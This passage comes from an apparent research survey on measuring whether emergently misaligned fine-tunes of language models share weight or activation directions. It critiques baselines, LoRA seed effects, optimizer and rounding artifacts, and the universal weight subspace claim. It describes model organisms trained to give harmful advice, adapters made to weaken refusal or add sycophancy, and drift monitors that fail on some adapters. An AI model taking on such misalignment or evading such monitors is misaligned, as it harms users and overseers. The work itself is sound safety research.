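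Neuroscientists have used this null for years, and it can change a study's conclusion. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made a reaching movement. They measured how much of the preparatory activity lay in the ten main directions of movement activity, relative to the most that any ten directions could capture, and found that it was close to zero. With 127 neurons in one monkey, ten isotropic random directions would capture only about 8% of the variance, so a low value looks like chance. But random subspaces drawn from the data's own covariance overlapped more than the real ones did, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of activity overlap less than they would by chance.

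A covariance-matched null can also include the effect under study and so hide it. Suppose a shared misalignment direction supplies half the squared length of every harmful update, and 50 other directions share the rest evenly. Two such updates have a signed cosine of about 0.5 and an average squared cosine of 0.255. If a researcher estimates the variances from these same updates without subtracting their mean, the participation ratio is 3.9, and the null predicts a squared cosine of 1/3.9, which is also about 0.255. A strong shared direction then looks like chance. If the researcher subtracts the mean, the participation ratio is 50 and the predicted squared cosine is 0.02. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of language models' answers, similarly centres its data because the shared mean would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

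Subtracting the mean doesn't always help. If some updates contain the direction and others its negative, their mean is zero and the direction remains in the covariance. Estimating Σ from harmless fine-tunes or neutral text is safer.

To test whether two updates overlap only because both favour, or both avoid, the strong directions of the base model's weight matrix W, a researcher can sort W's singular vectors into bands by strength (the top 50, the next 50 and so on) and randomly rotate one update within each band. This preserves the update's singular values and its energy in each band, but randomises its exact directions. Narrower bands make the test stricter. If two updates each have a leading direction inside the same band of ten, the expected squared cosine between those directions after rotation is 0.1. If each band contains a single vector, rotation can only flip its sign, so any shared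 direction that coincides with a base singular vector remains shared.

Gradients from unrelated text preserve the most structure from the pretrained model, because they come from the same weights and contain real activations and errors, including their mean and covariance. In Nadaf's experiment, comparison with these gradients showed that the cosine for insecure code was ordinary, which comparison with random directions could not have shown. This baseline can still hide a real effect if the comparison text produces some of it too. Shuffled insecure code still contains insecure code, and training on the educational control can itself produce some misalignment. The gradients also describe only the start of training. The low cosines of the finished organisms suggest that an update can change character during training, so first-step gradients cannot replace a matched benign control.

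## Overlap that comes from initialization, optimizer and precision

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often also share a training recipe, including the random initial LoRA weights, the optimizer, the weight decay and the number format of the weights. These choices can make unrelated updates look alike, and some can also hide a real similarity.

### The starting directions of LoRA

A LoRA update is the product BA, with A random and B zero at the start. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *LoRA-TSD*, give the gradients for the two factors as

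gradient for A = BᵀG, gradient for B = GAᵀ

While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first step changes only B. Every row of BA is a linear combination of the rows of A, so the update affects only the output for inputs with a component in the r-dimensional space spanned by those rows, whatever the training data.

Two runs that start from the same LoRA matrix A have an input-side overlap of 1 after the first step, even if one trains on bad medical advice and the other on Python code. If each run starts from a different random A, the expected overlap is r/d, which is 0.006 for rank r = 32 in d = 5,120 dimensions.

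A begins to change at the second step, but the effect of a shared initialization can last. Suppose each run moves every row of A in a random direction by half the row's length. Matching rows in the two runs then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, which gives an overlap of 0.64, about 100 times the level expected by chance.

In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on classification and summarisation. The LoRA A matrices were highly similar across the two tasks when the runs shared a seed, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even on the same task. The A matrices also changed little during training, and mostly in magnitude rather than direction.

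Earlier studies had attributed the similarity of A matrices to shared knowledge. One of them, *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), trained LoRA updates on several clients' data. The clients' A matrices ended up similar to one another but different from their starting values. A common initialization could still explain the similarity, since matrices can move far from their starting values and still resemble each other.

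The amount of data probably affects how long the starting directions matter. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) concludes that they matter when labelled examples are few and become less important when data is abundant.

This problem affects comparisons of output directions less, because the columns of B come from the gradient's output directions and A only determines how they combine. Ban and Ji found that B matrices from different seeds were more alike than the A matrices were. Some of that similarity may come from the pretrained model.

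### How different seeds hide agreement

Different seeds can also make two similar runs look unrelated. After one plain gradient step of size η, the update is −ηGAᵀA. When r is much smaller than d, AᵀA is close to a multiple of the projection onto the row space of A. Two runs with the same gradient but different A's therefore have updates that contain different random parts of that gradient, and the average signed cosine between the updates is r/d, or 0.006 in the example.

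Unless A changes, more training cannot raise the signed cosine above the largest cosine between the two row spaces, which is about 0.16 for two random 32-dimensional subspaces of R^5120. This limit may help explain why separately trained LoRA updates for two sets of school maths problems had cosines near zero in *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026). The updates became similar when training included a penalty for pointing in different directions.

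If two updates share the same A but have unrelated B matrices, the cosine between them still has an expected value of zero, but its standard deviation rises to 1/√(5,120 × 32), or 0.0025, about 13 times the value when the A matrices differ. More importantly, sharing A lets any agreement between the gradients within A's row space appear in the updates.

Seed-to-seed overlap can be a misleading upper reference for LoRA, because two runs on different data with the same initial A matrix may overlap more on the input side than two runs on the same data with different ones. In a fair comparison, the two runs in a pair start from the same A in both pairs or in neither.

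### Seeds in published adapters

Published LoRA collections differ in how they use seeds. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes insecure-code fine-tunes at 18 LoRA ranks, with three random seeds per rank. praxisresearch's *Prevention* collection has five adapters, labelled with seeds 0 to 4. Each is a first-stage fine-tune and the base for a second-stage run with the same seed, so the second-stage runs do not all start from the same weights. Other researchers use one seed throughout, as Paul did for the preference-trained adapters described below.

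It is unclear whether the widely used medical, financial and sports model organisms were trained with the same seed. Anyone with the adapter files can test for a shared initialization by comparing the A matrices. An input-side overlap near r/d suggests different initializations, while an overlap far above it, especially between unrelated tasks, suggests a shared one. This test is more reliable than comparing seed numbers, because the same seed can produce different initial A matrices if the rank or the list of adapted layers changes. Studies that pool many adapters to look for a universal subspace need the same check.

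### Adam and Muon

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, whose first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. This can flatten a very uneven spectrum. For example, a gradient with rows (10, 1) and (1, −0.1) has 99.96% of its energy in its strongest direction. Keeping only the signs gives rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which split the energy equally between two directions. Entries near zero now have the same weight as the largest ones, so noise in them can add many weak directions to the update.

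The signed cosine between two first steps is the share of entries whose signs agree minus the share whose signs disagree. If 51% agree, the cosine is 0.02. When the entries of two gradients behave like Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the cosine of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ, or about 0.64ρ when ρ is small. Adam therefore shrinks a weak similarity between gradients by about a third if it is spread over all the entries. It can shrink a similarity much more if a few very large entries account for most of it.

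At each later step, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less. Two datasets that consistently push the same weights in the same direction can therefore produce similar updates even if the gradients for those weights are small.

Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole matrices, splits the averaged gradient into singular directions and gives them all nearly the same strength. A square matrix whose singular directions are all equally strong has a stable rank equal to its full rank, compared with 25% of full rank for noise. A single Muon step can therefore be less concentrated than noise, and its "top 16 directions" are close to arbitrary. Over many steps, recurring directions can still come to dominate the total update.

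Muon can also hide a strong shared direction. Suppose two gradients for an 896 × 896 matrix share one direction that holds 90% of the energy in each, and their other 895 directions are unrelated. Their cosine is about 0.9. After Muon evens out the singular values, the shared direction holds 1/896 of the energy, and the expected cosine falls to about 0.001. Conversely, agreement among many weak directions would become easier to see.

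These predictions are for single steps. No published experiment appears to have trained the same organisms with different optimizers and compared the overlap of their updates. Andriianov and colleagues adapted Muon to LoRA and compared optimizers on six benchmarks, but measured task performance rather than overlap. Altaf, who used Adam with weight decay switched off, lists updates from other optimizers as a possible further baseline. Until someone measures overlap across optimizers, a chance baseline from Adam runs should not be used for organisms trained with Muon.

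### Training objective and training method

Paul's study gives some evidence on how much an update's geometry depends on the training method. Paul built 38 rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Adapters | Number | Method | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | Varied |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO with reversed preferences | 42 |
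| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO with reversed preferences | 42 |
| Weakened refusal | 6 | Activation directions written into the weights | – |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Activation directions written into the weights | – |
| Earlier prototypes | 4 | DPO | – |

For each matrix, Paul computed the update's size, measures of its concentration, and the cosines between its top output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then tested whether a simple classifier could use these features to tell the groups apart. The classifier's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed.

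The AUC was 1.00 for separating healthy from drifted adapters and for all six pairs of groups that Paul compared. The cosines with the healthy average contributed most. Measures of size correlated with the length of training but did not identify the objective.

The comparison of healthy and DPO adapters confounds several differences. Every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning, and no DPO adapter was trained on ordinary preferences, so the classifier could have separated them by training method alone. Their seeds also differed. The correlation between geometry and harmful compliance has the same weakness, because Paul found that it mainly reflects the difference between healthy and drifted adapters.

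The two inverted objectives make a better comparison because those runs share a seed and all their settings. But this pair's test set had only five adapters. Within each objective, the adapters also differ mainly in how long they trained, from 50 to 2,000 steps on 200 examples, so they may resemble snapshots of one run more than independent runs. The classifier might have recognised the particular examples instead of the objective. Training adapters with new seeds and new samples of preferences would distinguish these explanations.

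After training on healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier gave every adapter built from activation directions a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Because of this failure, Paul advises calibrating monitors separately for each method. However, the test was harsh, because Paul built these adapters without gradient descent and they produced incoherent text. An automatic safety classifier marked almost all of their output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. The result shows that the drift classifier does not work on every kind of altered adapter, but it does not show how well the classifier would work on a functioning model trained by another method.

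Two training methods that both work can also produce different results on the same data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning did not. LoRA moved the model's activations towards a misalignment direction, and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. With an independently built direction, the sign of the shift changed for the instruction-tuned model, but the order of the two methods stayed the same. If a test finds no shared direction in two model organisms, the cause may therefore be their training methods rather than their data.

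### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing too large. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. Over a short run, the total shrinkage s is roughly the sum of ηλ over all steps. In full fine-tuning, the update is then approximately

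ΔW = −sW₀ + u

where u is the part that comes from the data. The first term is the same for every run with the same recipe. If the data parts of two updates are perpendicular to each other and to W₀, the inner product of the updates is s²‖W₀‖². Let ρ be the size of each update relative to W₀, so that ‖ΔW‖ = ρ‖W₀‖. Then

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (s/ρ)²

With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the shrinkage is 0.0001. If the update is 1% as large as the weights, decay adds 0.0001 to the cosine. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a decay strength of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, the shrinkage is 0.015. If the update is 5% as large as the weights, decay adds 0.09 to the cosine, more than the 0.080 that Altaf measured between two Wikipedia runs on Qwen.

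The cosine added by weight decay is always positive, so it resembles a genuine shared direction. It may have little effect on subspace overlap, however. In the second example, decay supplies 9% of the update's energy. In Altaf's Qwen model, the strongest direction of the pretrained weights holds 2.2% of their energy on average, so decay along that direction would contribute about 0.2% of the update's energy. By comparison, the strongest direction of Altaf's instruction update holds 4.2% of that update's energy.

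Researchers can estimate the overlap caused by weight decay from the weights alone. In this simple model, each update has a cosine of −s/ρ with W₀, and the shared term is the product of the two cosines. Removing each update's component along W₀ removes this term, but also anything the data contributed in that direction. Weight decay cannot explain the small positive cosines between unrelated datasets in Altaf's runs, which did not use it. LoRA avoids this term because W₀ is frozen and decay acts only on A and B.

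### Rounding in 16-bit weights

Many models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) shows that rounding erases any change smaller than 1/512 of a weight. For example, the bf16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 leaves it unchanged. Even a thousand such steps, which would double the weight in exact arithmetic, have no effect. Rounding erases ordinary weight decay for the same reason.

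The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training and round only the copy used for computation. Small steps then accumulate until they change the rounded value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that without the master copy, these steps are lost permanently. Even with the master copy, it is normal for rounded weights to stay unchanged between neighbouring checkpoints. In *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27% of the weights that changed in the 32-bit copy after one step also changed in bf16.

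In Singh's tests on models that control robots, training at a learning rate of 0.0001 without a master copy of the weights erased 79–99% of individual weight changes. The training loss still fell, so it did not reveal the problem. In one comparison at a low learning rate, the model succeeded on 5.1% of tasks without the copy and 80.9% with it.

Rounding can create overlap because whether a weight changes depends partly on its starting size, and all the runs share the same starting weights. Suppose only 20% of the weights are small enough to change, and all of them change in two unrelated runs. The two sets of changed weights are then identical, whereas independent sets of the same size would share only 11% of their combined members. The changes don't need to have the same sign in both runs, so the expected signed cosine can still be zero.

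The output directions may also overlap if the changed weights cluster in certain rows. Zhu and colleagues found this clustering in the query, key and value matrices of five models trained by reinforcement learning. If all the changes in a matrix with 896 rows fell in the same 224 rows, two random 16-dimensional output subspaces within those rows would overlap by 0.071 instead of 0.018. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone does not cause the pattern, because their training software kept a 32-bit optimizer state. In their account, the pretrained model determines where the larger changes fall, and rounding hides the smaller ones.

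LoRA mostly avoids the problem during training because B starts at zero, where bf16 numbers are very close together, and LoRA runs typically use higher learning rates. Singh estimates that at the default LoRA settings, almost no steps as large as the learning rate are lost to rounding, but did not measure smaller steps. The problem can return if someone merges the adapter into bf16 weights and then subtracts the original model. The difference contains rounding errors and usually no longer has rank r, so computing BA from the adapter files is better.

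For full fine-tunes, the basic check is to subtract the two sets of weights and count the exact zeros. Zhu and colleagues caution against counting every change below a fixed size as zero, because the spacing between bf16 numbers grows with their magnitude. They use a relative tolerance of 0.001, which for bf16 weights is equivalent to exact equality. By this test, 36–92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

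Altaf's first round of 16-bit runs would have failed this check. Zeros are also common in the updates of some released models, making up 14% of the entries in the Qwen2.5-1.5B instruction update, and 39% and 52% in the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The count can't be used to tell whether rounding happened during training or only when the developer saved the model.

For updates like these, Altaf also simulated the rounding error and calculated the share of each update's singular values that exceeded the largest one rounding could produce. The share was 78% for the Qwen update and 13% and 3% for the two OLMo stages. An overlap calculated from directions that don't exceed this threshold could be mostly rounding error.

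## The claim of a universal weight subspace

Common starting weights and a common training recipe can make unrelated fine-tunes of one model look alike. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1,100 models and makes the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture learn weights in the same few directions at each layer, whatever the task, data or initialization. If so, any two fine-tunes of one model would share directions, whether misaligned or harmless, and the overlap would not be evidence about misalignment. The results give fair support to the narrower claim that LoRA adapters trained on one base model share directions, but much weaker support to the claim that networks without a common ancestor do.

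### Pooling the weights of many models

Subspace overlap and signed cosine compare two updates at a time. A pooled spectral analysis instead stacks the weights of many models and looks for the directions that hold most of the variance of the whole stack. For LoRA adapters, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Take one of the two factors, A or B, from every adapter and stack its vectors as rows. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, 500 adapters of rank 16 give 8,000 rows, each with 4,096 numbers on the input side.
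2. Compute the average row, also called the feature-wise mean, and subtract it from every row.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result. Each direction's share of the total squared length is its explained variance.
4. Keep the strongest directions, either a fixed number (often 16) or as many as it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance.
5. To reconstruct an adapter, project its rows onto these directions and add the average row back.

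In this form the method is ordinary principal component analysis. A more general version repeats the decomposition along other axes of the stack.

Kaushik and colleagues report that a few directions, often 16 or fewer, account for most of the variance in each family of models. They also reconstructed models left out of the stack, which is a stronger test because directions fitted to one set of models may not fit another.

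| Models | Number | Measure on unseen models | Original | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 450 | Rouge-L, nine tasks | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL adapters | About 300 | CLIP score, ten styles | 19.73 | 19.83 |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 9 | Accuracy, five datasets | 81.0% | 77.9% |

Rouge-L measures how closely a model's answer matches a reference text, and the CLIP score measures how well a generated image matches its description. Vision transformers and ResNets both classify images. The fall in accuracy means that the transformers make about 40% more errors. Kaushik and colleagues also analysed 50 models based on LLaMA-3 8B, and their only evidence for these models is the spectrum.

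### The reference curve and the leftover directions

A sharply falling spectrum is evidence of sharing only if unrelated models would have a flatter one. The paper's opening figure includes a black curve for "independent subspaces". In the caption, Kaushik and colleagues say this curve represents the naive expectation that models learn distinct directions, but they don't say how they built it.

The comparison depends heavily on how the baseline curve is built. For isotropic noise with 8,000 rows and 4,096 columns, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the top 16 directions together hold about 1% of the variance. Trained weights easily exceed that because the activations and gradients that shape them are uneven. A baseline built from adapters trained on meaningless data would be harder to exceed.

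Some of the numerical thresholds are also weak evidence of low rank. Kaushik and colleagues note that most directions in the LLaMA models explain less than 0.001 of the variance, but the average share in a space of 4,096 dimensions is 0.00024. In 50 matrices of pure noise, each 4,096 × 4,096, no direction would explain more than about 0.0003. One of their rules for choosing directions discards any that explain less than 1% of the variance. At most 100 directions can explain 1% each, so this rule always returns a small subspace.

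To check that the top directions matter, Kaushik and colleagues removed them and reconstructed the Mistral adapters from the strongest of the remaining directions, which they call the secondary subspace. Performance fell sharply. But the decomposition sorts directions by variance, so an equal number of leftover directions always captures less of it, and Kaushik and colleagues describe no adjustment for this.

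Suppose the top 16 directions hold 60% of the squared length of both A and B, and the next 16 hold 5%. The first reconstruction then keeps about 77% of each factor's length, and the second about 22%. Since the update is the product BA, it keeps very roughly 60% of its length in the first reconstruction and 5% in the second. An adapter at a twentieth of its strength would barely change the base model, whichever directions it used. A fair control would scale the second reconstruction up to the size of the first, or add directions until it held as much squared length.

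### Centering and the common ancestor

For full weights, the largest problem is the pretrained matrix W₀. In *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter modeless objected that the "500 Vision Transformers" were fine-tunes of one base model, so their similarity was unsurprising. The paper's first version describes these transformers as randomly initialized, but Kaushik and colleagues list them in an appendix as fine-tuned models, under the name of a single pretrained transformer.

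Subtracting the average row does not remove the pretrained weights W₀ that the models share. Model t has weights W₀ + ΔWₜ, so every model's block of rows contains W₀. The average row is a single vector, so subtracting it removes only what all the rows of W₀ have in common and leaves the differences between them. If each update has 5% of the norm of W₀ and is unrelated to it, the updates supply only about 0.25% of the stack's squared norm. The spectrum then comes almost entirely from W₀, and 500 identical copies of W₀ would give nearly the same plot.

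A small example shows how this can create a shared direction. Let W₀ have the rows (10, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0). One fine-tune adds (0, 1, 0) to the first row and subtracts it from the second. Another does the same with (0, 0, 1). The two updates are perpendicular. When we stack the four fine-tuned rows, their average is zero, so centering changes nothing. The strongest direction then explains 402/404 of the variance, or 99.5%. If we subtract W₀ instead, two directions explain 50% each, as expected for unrelated updates.

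Subtracting the average model, entry by entry, also removes W₀, but it removes the average update too. In a collection of misaligned fine-tunes, that average update could be the direction a researcher hopes to find. Subtracting the pretrained weights directly is better when they are available.

Kaushik and colleagues do subtract the average model in the theory they added to the revised paper. For their experiments, they describe subtracting a feature-wise mean. If a feature is a column of the weight matrix, as it is for the adapters, this leaves W₀ in the stack. If they flattened each matrix into one long row, the feature-wise mean is the average model, and subtracting it removes W₀ from the spectrum. But the reconstruction then adds the average model back, so every reconstructed transformer starts out close to the pretrained one.

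Either way, the ancestor may account for much of the 87.8% accuracy on unseen transformers. The analysis excludes the first and last layers, so each transformer presumably also kept its own classifier. *Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging* reports that the part of the pretrained weights along their dominant singular vectors is essential for good performance across tasks, which supports the ancestor's role. A useful control would replace an unseen transformer's middle layers with those of the average model and measure its accuracy without fitted coefficients.

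Other commenters replied to the objection by arguing that the fine-tuning datasets had little in common, and that the degree of compression was surprising even for fine-tunes of one model. The differences between datasets do make shared data a poor explanation, but the models still share their starting weights, W₀. Because W₀ dominates the spectrum, nobody can use it to judge how compressible the fine-tuning updates were.

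The collections are also less diverse than their size suggests. More than half of the GPT-2 models that Kaushik and colleagues list come from one Hugging Face account and have closely related names. Many of the vision transformers' names differ only in a setting, such as the dropout or learning rate. Treating such models as independent samples overstates the evidence for a subspace common to all tasks.

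### What adapters can share without W₀

An adapter file contains A and B but not W₀, so the ancestor cannot dominate the spectrum in the same way. The Mistral adapters are therefore the best evidence in the paper, particularly the result on unseen tasks. The score of the reconstructed adapters depended on how many others Kaushik and colleagues used to find the directions:

| Adapters in the stack | Rouge-L on nine unseen tasks |
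|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters | 73.7 |

A reconstruction from 450 other adapters loses only 1.4 points, so the adapters for different tasks seem to have much in common. But the improvement from 50 to 250 adapters is hard to reconcile with a subspace of only 16 important directions. Fifty adapters of rank 16 already supply 800 vectors per factor, which should be enough to find those 16 directions. The unseen tasks may also depend on weaker directions that appear only in a larger collection.

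The comparison also needs the score of Mistral without any adapter. If the base model scored 55 on these tasks, the first 50 adapters would have contributed almost nothing. The image results also lack a score for the model without an adapter. The reconstructed Stable Diffusion adapters scored slightly higher than the originals, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest may reflect the removal of noise. It could also mean that the CLIP score hardly depends on the adapter.

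Even a real shared subspace could come from the common base model or, on the input side, from a common random seed. If all 500 adapters started from the same rank-16 matrix A, the stack would have 16 dominant directions before training began, or 15 after subtracting the average row. A common seed would not create shared directions in the B matrices, so separate results for A and B would help identify the cause.

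Kaushik and colleagues point out a further limitation. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so many pairs of factors give the same update. Choosing R as ten times the identity matrix makes A ten times smaller and B ten times larger without changing the model. That adapter would then count for a hundredth as much in the pooled variance of A and a hundred times as much in that of B. The method therefore describes the factors as training happened to leave them. Kaushik and colleagues note that an analysis of ΔW itself would avoid the problem.

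Two adapters can also share input and output directions but have different updates. With 16 directions on each side, an update has 16 × 16 = 256 free coefficients. If two adapters had random coefficients, their signed cosine would have a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06, compared with 0.0002 for unrelated updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Under the universal hypothesis, a cosine of 0.1 between two misaligned adapters would therefore be unremarkable, and a subspace overlap near 1 would be expected.

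### Networks trained from scratch

Models trained from scratch have no pretrained W₀, so they could provide much stronger evidence for universality. But the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so two transformers could learn the same function from different random starts and their weights could still appear unrelated. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites the universal subspace as evidence of shared structure in trained weights, but calls the finding "still preliminary".

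Kaushik and colleagues avoid the ordering problem in their main test, which uses nine ResNet-50 models trained from scratch on datasets that include photographs, faces and medical scans. These networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image, with one kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Kaushik and colleagues stack the kernels from all the models as rows of one matrix. Permuting the channels only reorders the rows, so it cannot affect the spectrum.

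But this method discards most of what distinguishes one network from another. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine numbers, so the "low-dimensional subspace" lies in a space of nine dimensions. About half of the convolutional weights in a standard ResNet-50 belong to 1 × 1 kernels, for which each row is a single number that any basis reproduces exactly.

Accuracy on unseen models rises from 56.7% when the reconstruction keeps 60% of the variance to 77.9% at 80% and 80.4% at 90%. High accuracy at 90% is not evidence that the models share a subspace, because if the nine numbers in each kernel were independent noise, keeping 90% of the variance would require all nine directions, and the reconstruction would be perfect.

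The results at lower thresholds show a real regularity. At a threshold of 80%, Kaushik and colleagues needed 2.10 million coefficients per model. A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 × 3 kernels, so they used fewer than two coefficients per kernel, whereas fitting noise would take eight. Kernels from different networks evidently have similar spatial shapes. This is plausible for any network that processes images, and earlier studies found that the first layers of such networks learn similar edge detectors. However, the shared basis for a layer of 3 × 3 kernels contains at most 81 numbers, while the millions of coefficients that specify how the channels connect remain different for each model.

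A test on 20 image generators also uses 3 × 3 kernels, so it has the same limitation. Another test, on 20 small networks that generate 3D shapes, uses ordinary weight matrices trained from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues kept 95% of the variance, and the average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. The reconstructions they display use directions fitted to a stack that included the target model. If the method kept enough of these directions, they would preserve most of each model's weights even if the models shared nothing.

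They also score each collection of models for suitability before looking for a subspace. The nine ResNets score 0.0183, which they consider poor, so they treat the accuracy of the reconstructions as a lower bound. The score reflects the number and apparent quality of the models, not whether their weights align. Using the score this way makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a failure could be blamed on the models even though a success counts as support.

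### What the theorems establish

The paper's main theorem concerns how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of models. Let fₜ be the ideal predictor for task t, and let S be the average of fₜ ⊗ fₜ over all tasks, which plays the role of a covariance matrix. The shared subspace is the span of the k strongest eigenvectors of S. With T trained models, the error in the estimated subspace is at most

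(2/γₖ) × [c₁B²√(ln(c₂/δ)/T) + training error]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γₖ is the gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next, B bounds the size of the predictors, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Ten times as many models reduce the first term by a factor of about 3.2.

Every collection of tasks has k strongest eigenvectors, even if they explain very little, so the theorem cannot show that a small subspace captures most of what networks learn. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that the theorem concerns estimation only. They leave to future work the controlled experiments that would separate the effects of architecture, initialization and training.

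A second theorem, added in the revision, gives conditions under which two networks trained on the same data distribution would learn similar subspaces. Its central assumption is that training selects the strongest directions of each layer's inputs. Kaushik and colleagues say that nobody has established this for general nonlinear networks. If the assumption holds, the covariance of the activations determines the shared subspace, and a null matched to that covariance would already account for the subspace.

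## Activation directions and attention heads shared by misaligned models

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues intervened on activations, because comparing weights cannot show whether a shared direction affects behaviour. In organisms built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, they found that removing a direction taken from one organism reduced misalignment in another. This is better evidence of sharing than an overlap between weights, but it does not show what the organisms share. It could be harmfulness, a style of answering, or a direction that influences almost everything the model does.

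### A direction that transfers between organisms

Soligo and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction at each of the model's 48 layers, which is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned answers. Adding the direction from a central layer to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. The chat model had not been trained on the harmful data, so the direction could already produce misalignment before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models may therefore share the direction because they all started from the same chat model.

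Soligo and colleagues ran the ablations on a minimal organism, which they trained on bad medical advice using only nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, each on the matrix through which an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. It gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own direction lowered the rate to 0%, and removing the same direction from every layer lowered it to 1%.

They then took one direction from this model and removed it from a model fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice, which had 336 adapters. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models differed in training data and in the number of matrices that training changed, so a shared training recipe probably doesn't explain the transfer. But both had the same base model and were trained on requests for advice.

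The minimal organism had also learned something specific to its dataset. Each of its nine rank-1 adapters adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that varies from token to token. Soligo and colleagues trained classifiers on these nine numbers. Two of the adapters contributed most to distinguishing medical misaligned answers from other misaligned answers, while six others helped distinguish misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical topics. The classifiers were weak, with at most 69% accuracy, but steering with the two groups of adapters gave consistent results.

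### Similar activations from dissimilar weights

A single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, so the vector it adds, b, is a misalignment direction in weight space. Soligo and colleagues found that b has a cosine of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction at the same layer, though one might expect the two to match. That cosine is about three standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but the directions are still nearly orthogonal.

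Removing the mean-difference direction from b at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the same direction from the residual stream reduced it by 76% at that layer and by 98% when done at every layer. The 30% drop is surprisingly large, because b has a cosine of only 0.04 with the direction, so the removed component contains just 0.16% of b's squared length. Removing equally small random components from b would show how much of the drop is sampling noise.

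The rest of b seems to cause misalignment through a different mechanism. Soligo and colleagues steered with b and with the mean-difference direction separately, and the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors. Later layers are nonlinear, so two almost perpendicular vectors can have similar effects downstream.

A comparison of weights could miss this kind of sharing. If the b vectors of two organisms each had a cosine of 0.04 with the same misalignment direction and were otherwise unrelated, their expected cosine with each other would be 0.0016, and chance alone produces cosines about nine times that size.

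### What a high cosine measures

The cosines above 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues found between organisms' activation directions may come largely from the text of the answers. Even the original chat model has different average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, because the answers contain different words. Call this difference v₀. If two organisms read the same answers, their directions are v₀ + e₁ and v₀ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the changes due to fine-tuning. Suppose e₁ and e₂ are each half as long as v₀ and perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then

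1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

although fine-tuning changed the two models in unrelated ways. Using each organism's own answers makes the calculation less exact but does not remove the problem, since misaligned answers from different organisms may differ from aligned ones in similar ways. A simple control is to run the same answers through the original chat model, compute v₀, and compare what remains after subtracting it.

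Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 can also have very different effects on behaviour. Soligo and colleagues extracted separate directions for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance from one model. These had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, yet steering with the gender direction could make all of the model's misaligned answers sexist.

### Agreement across datasets and base models

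Later studies compared organisms trained on a wider range of data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on six harmful datasets. They had each model answer 350 questions and computed its harm direction as the average activation over its harmful answers minus the average over the rest. In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, Hunter compared six organisms that three groups had trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test whether the format of the training data matters, Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets from advice into code.

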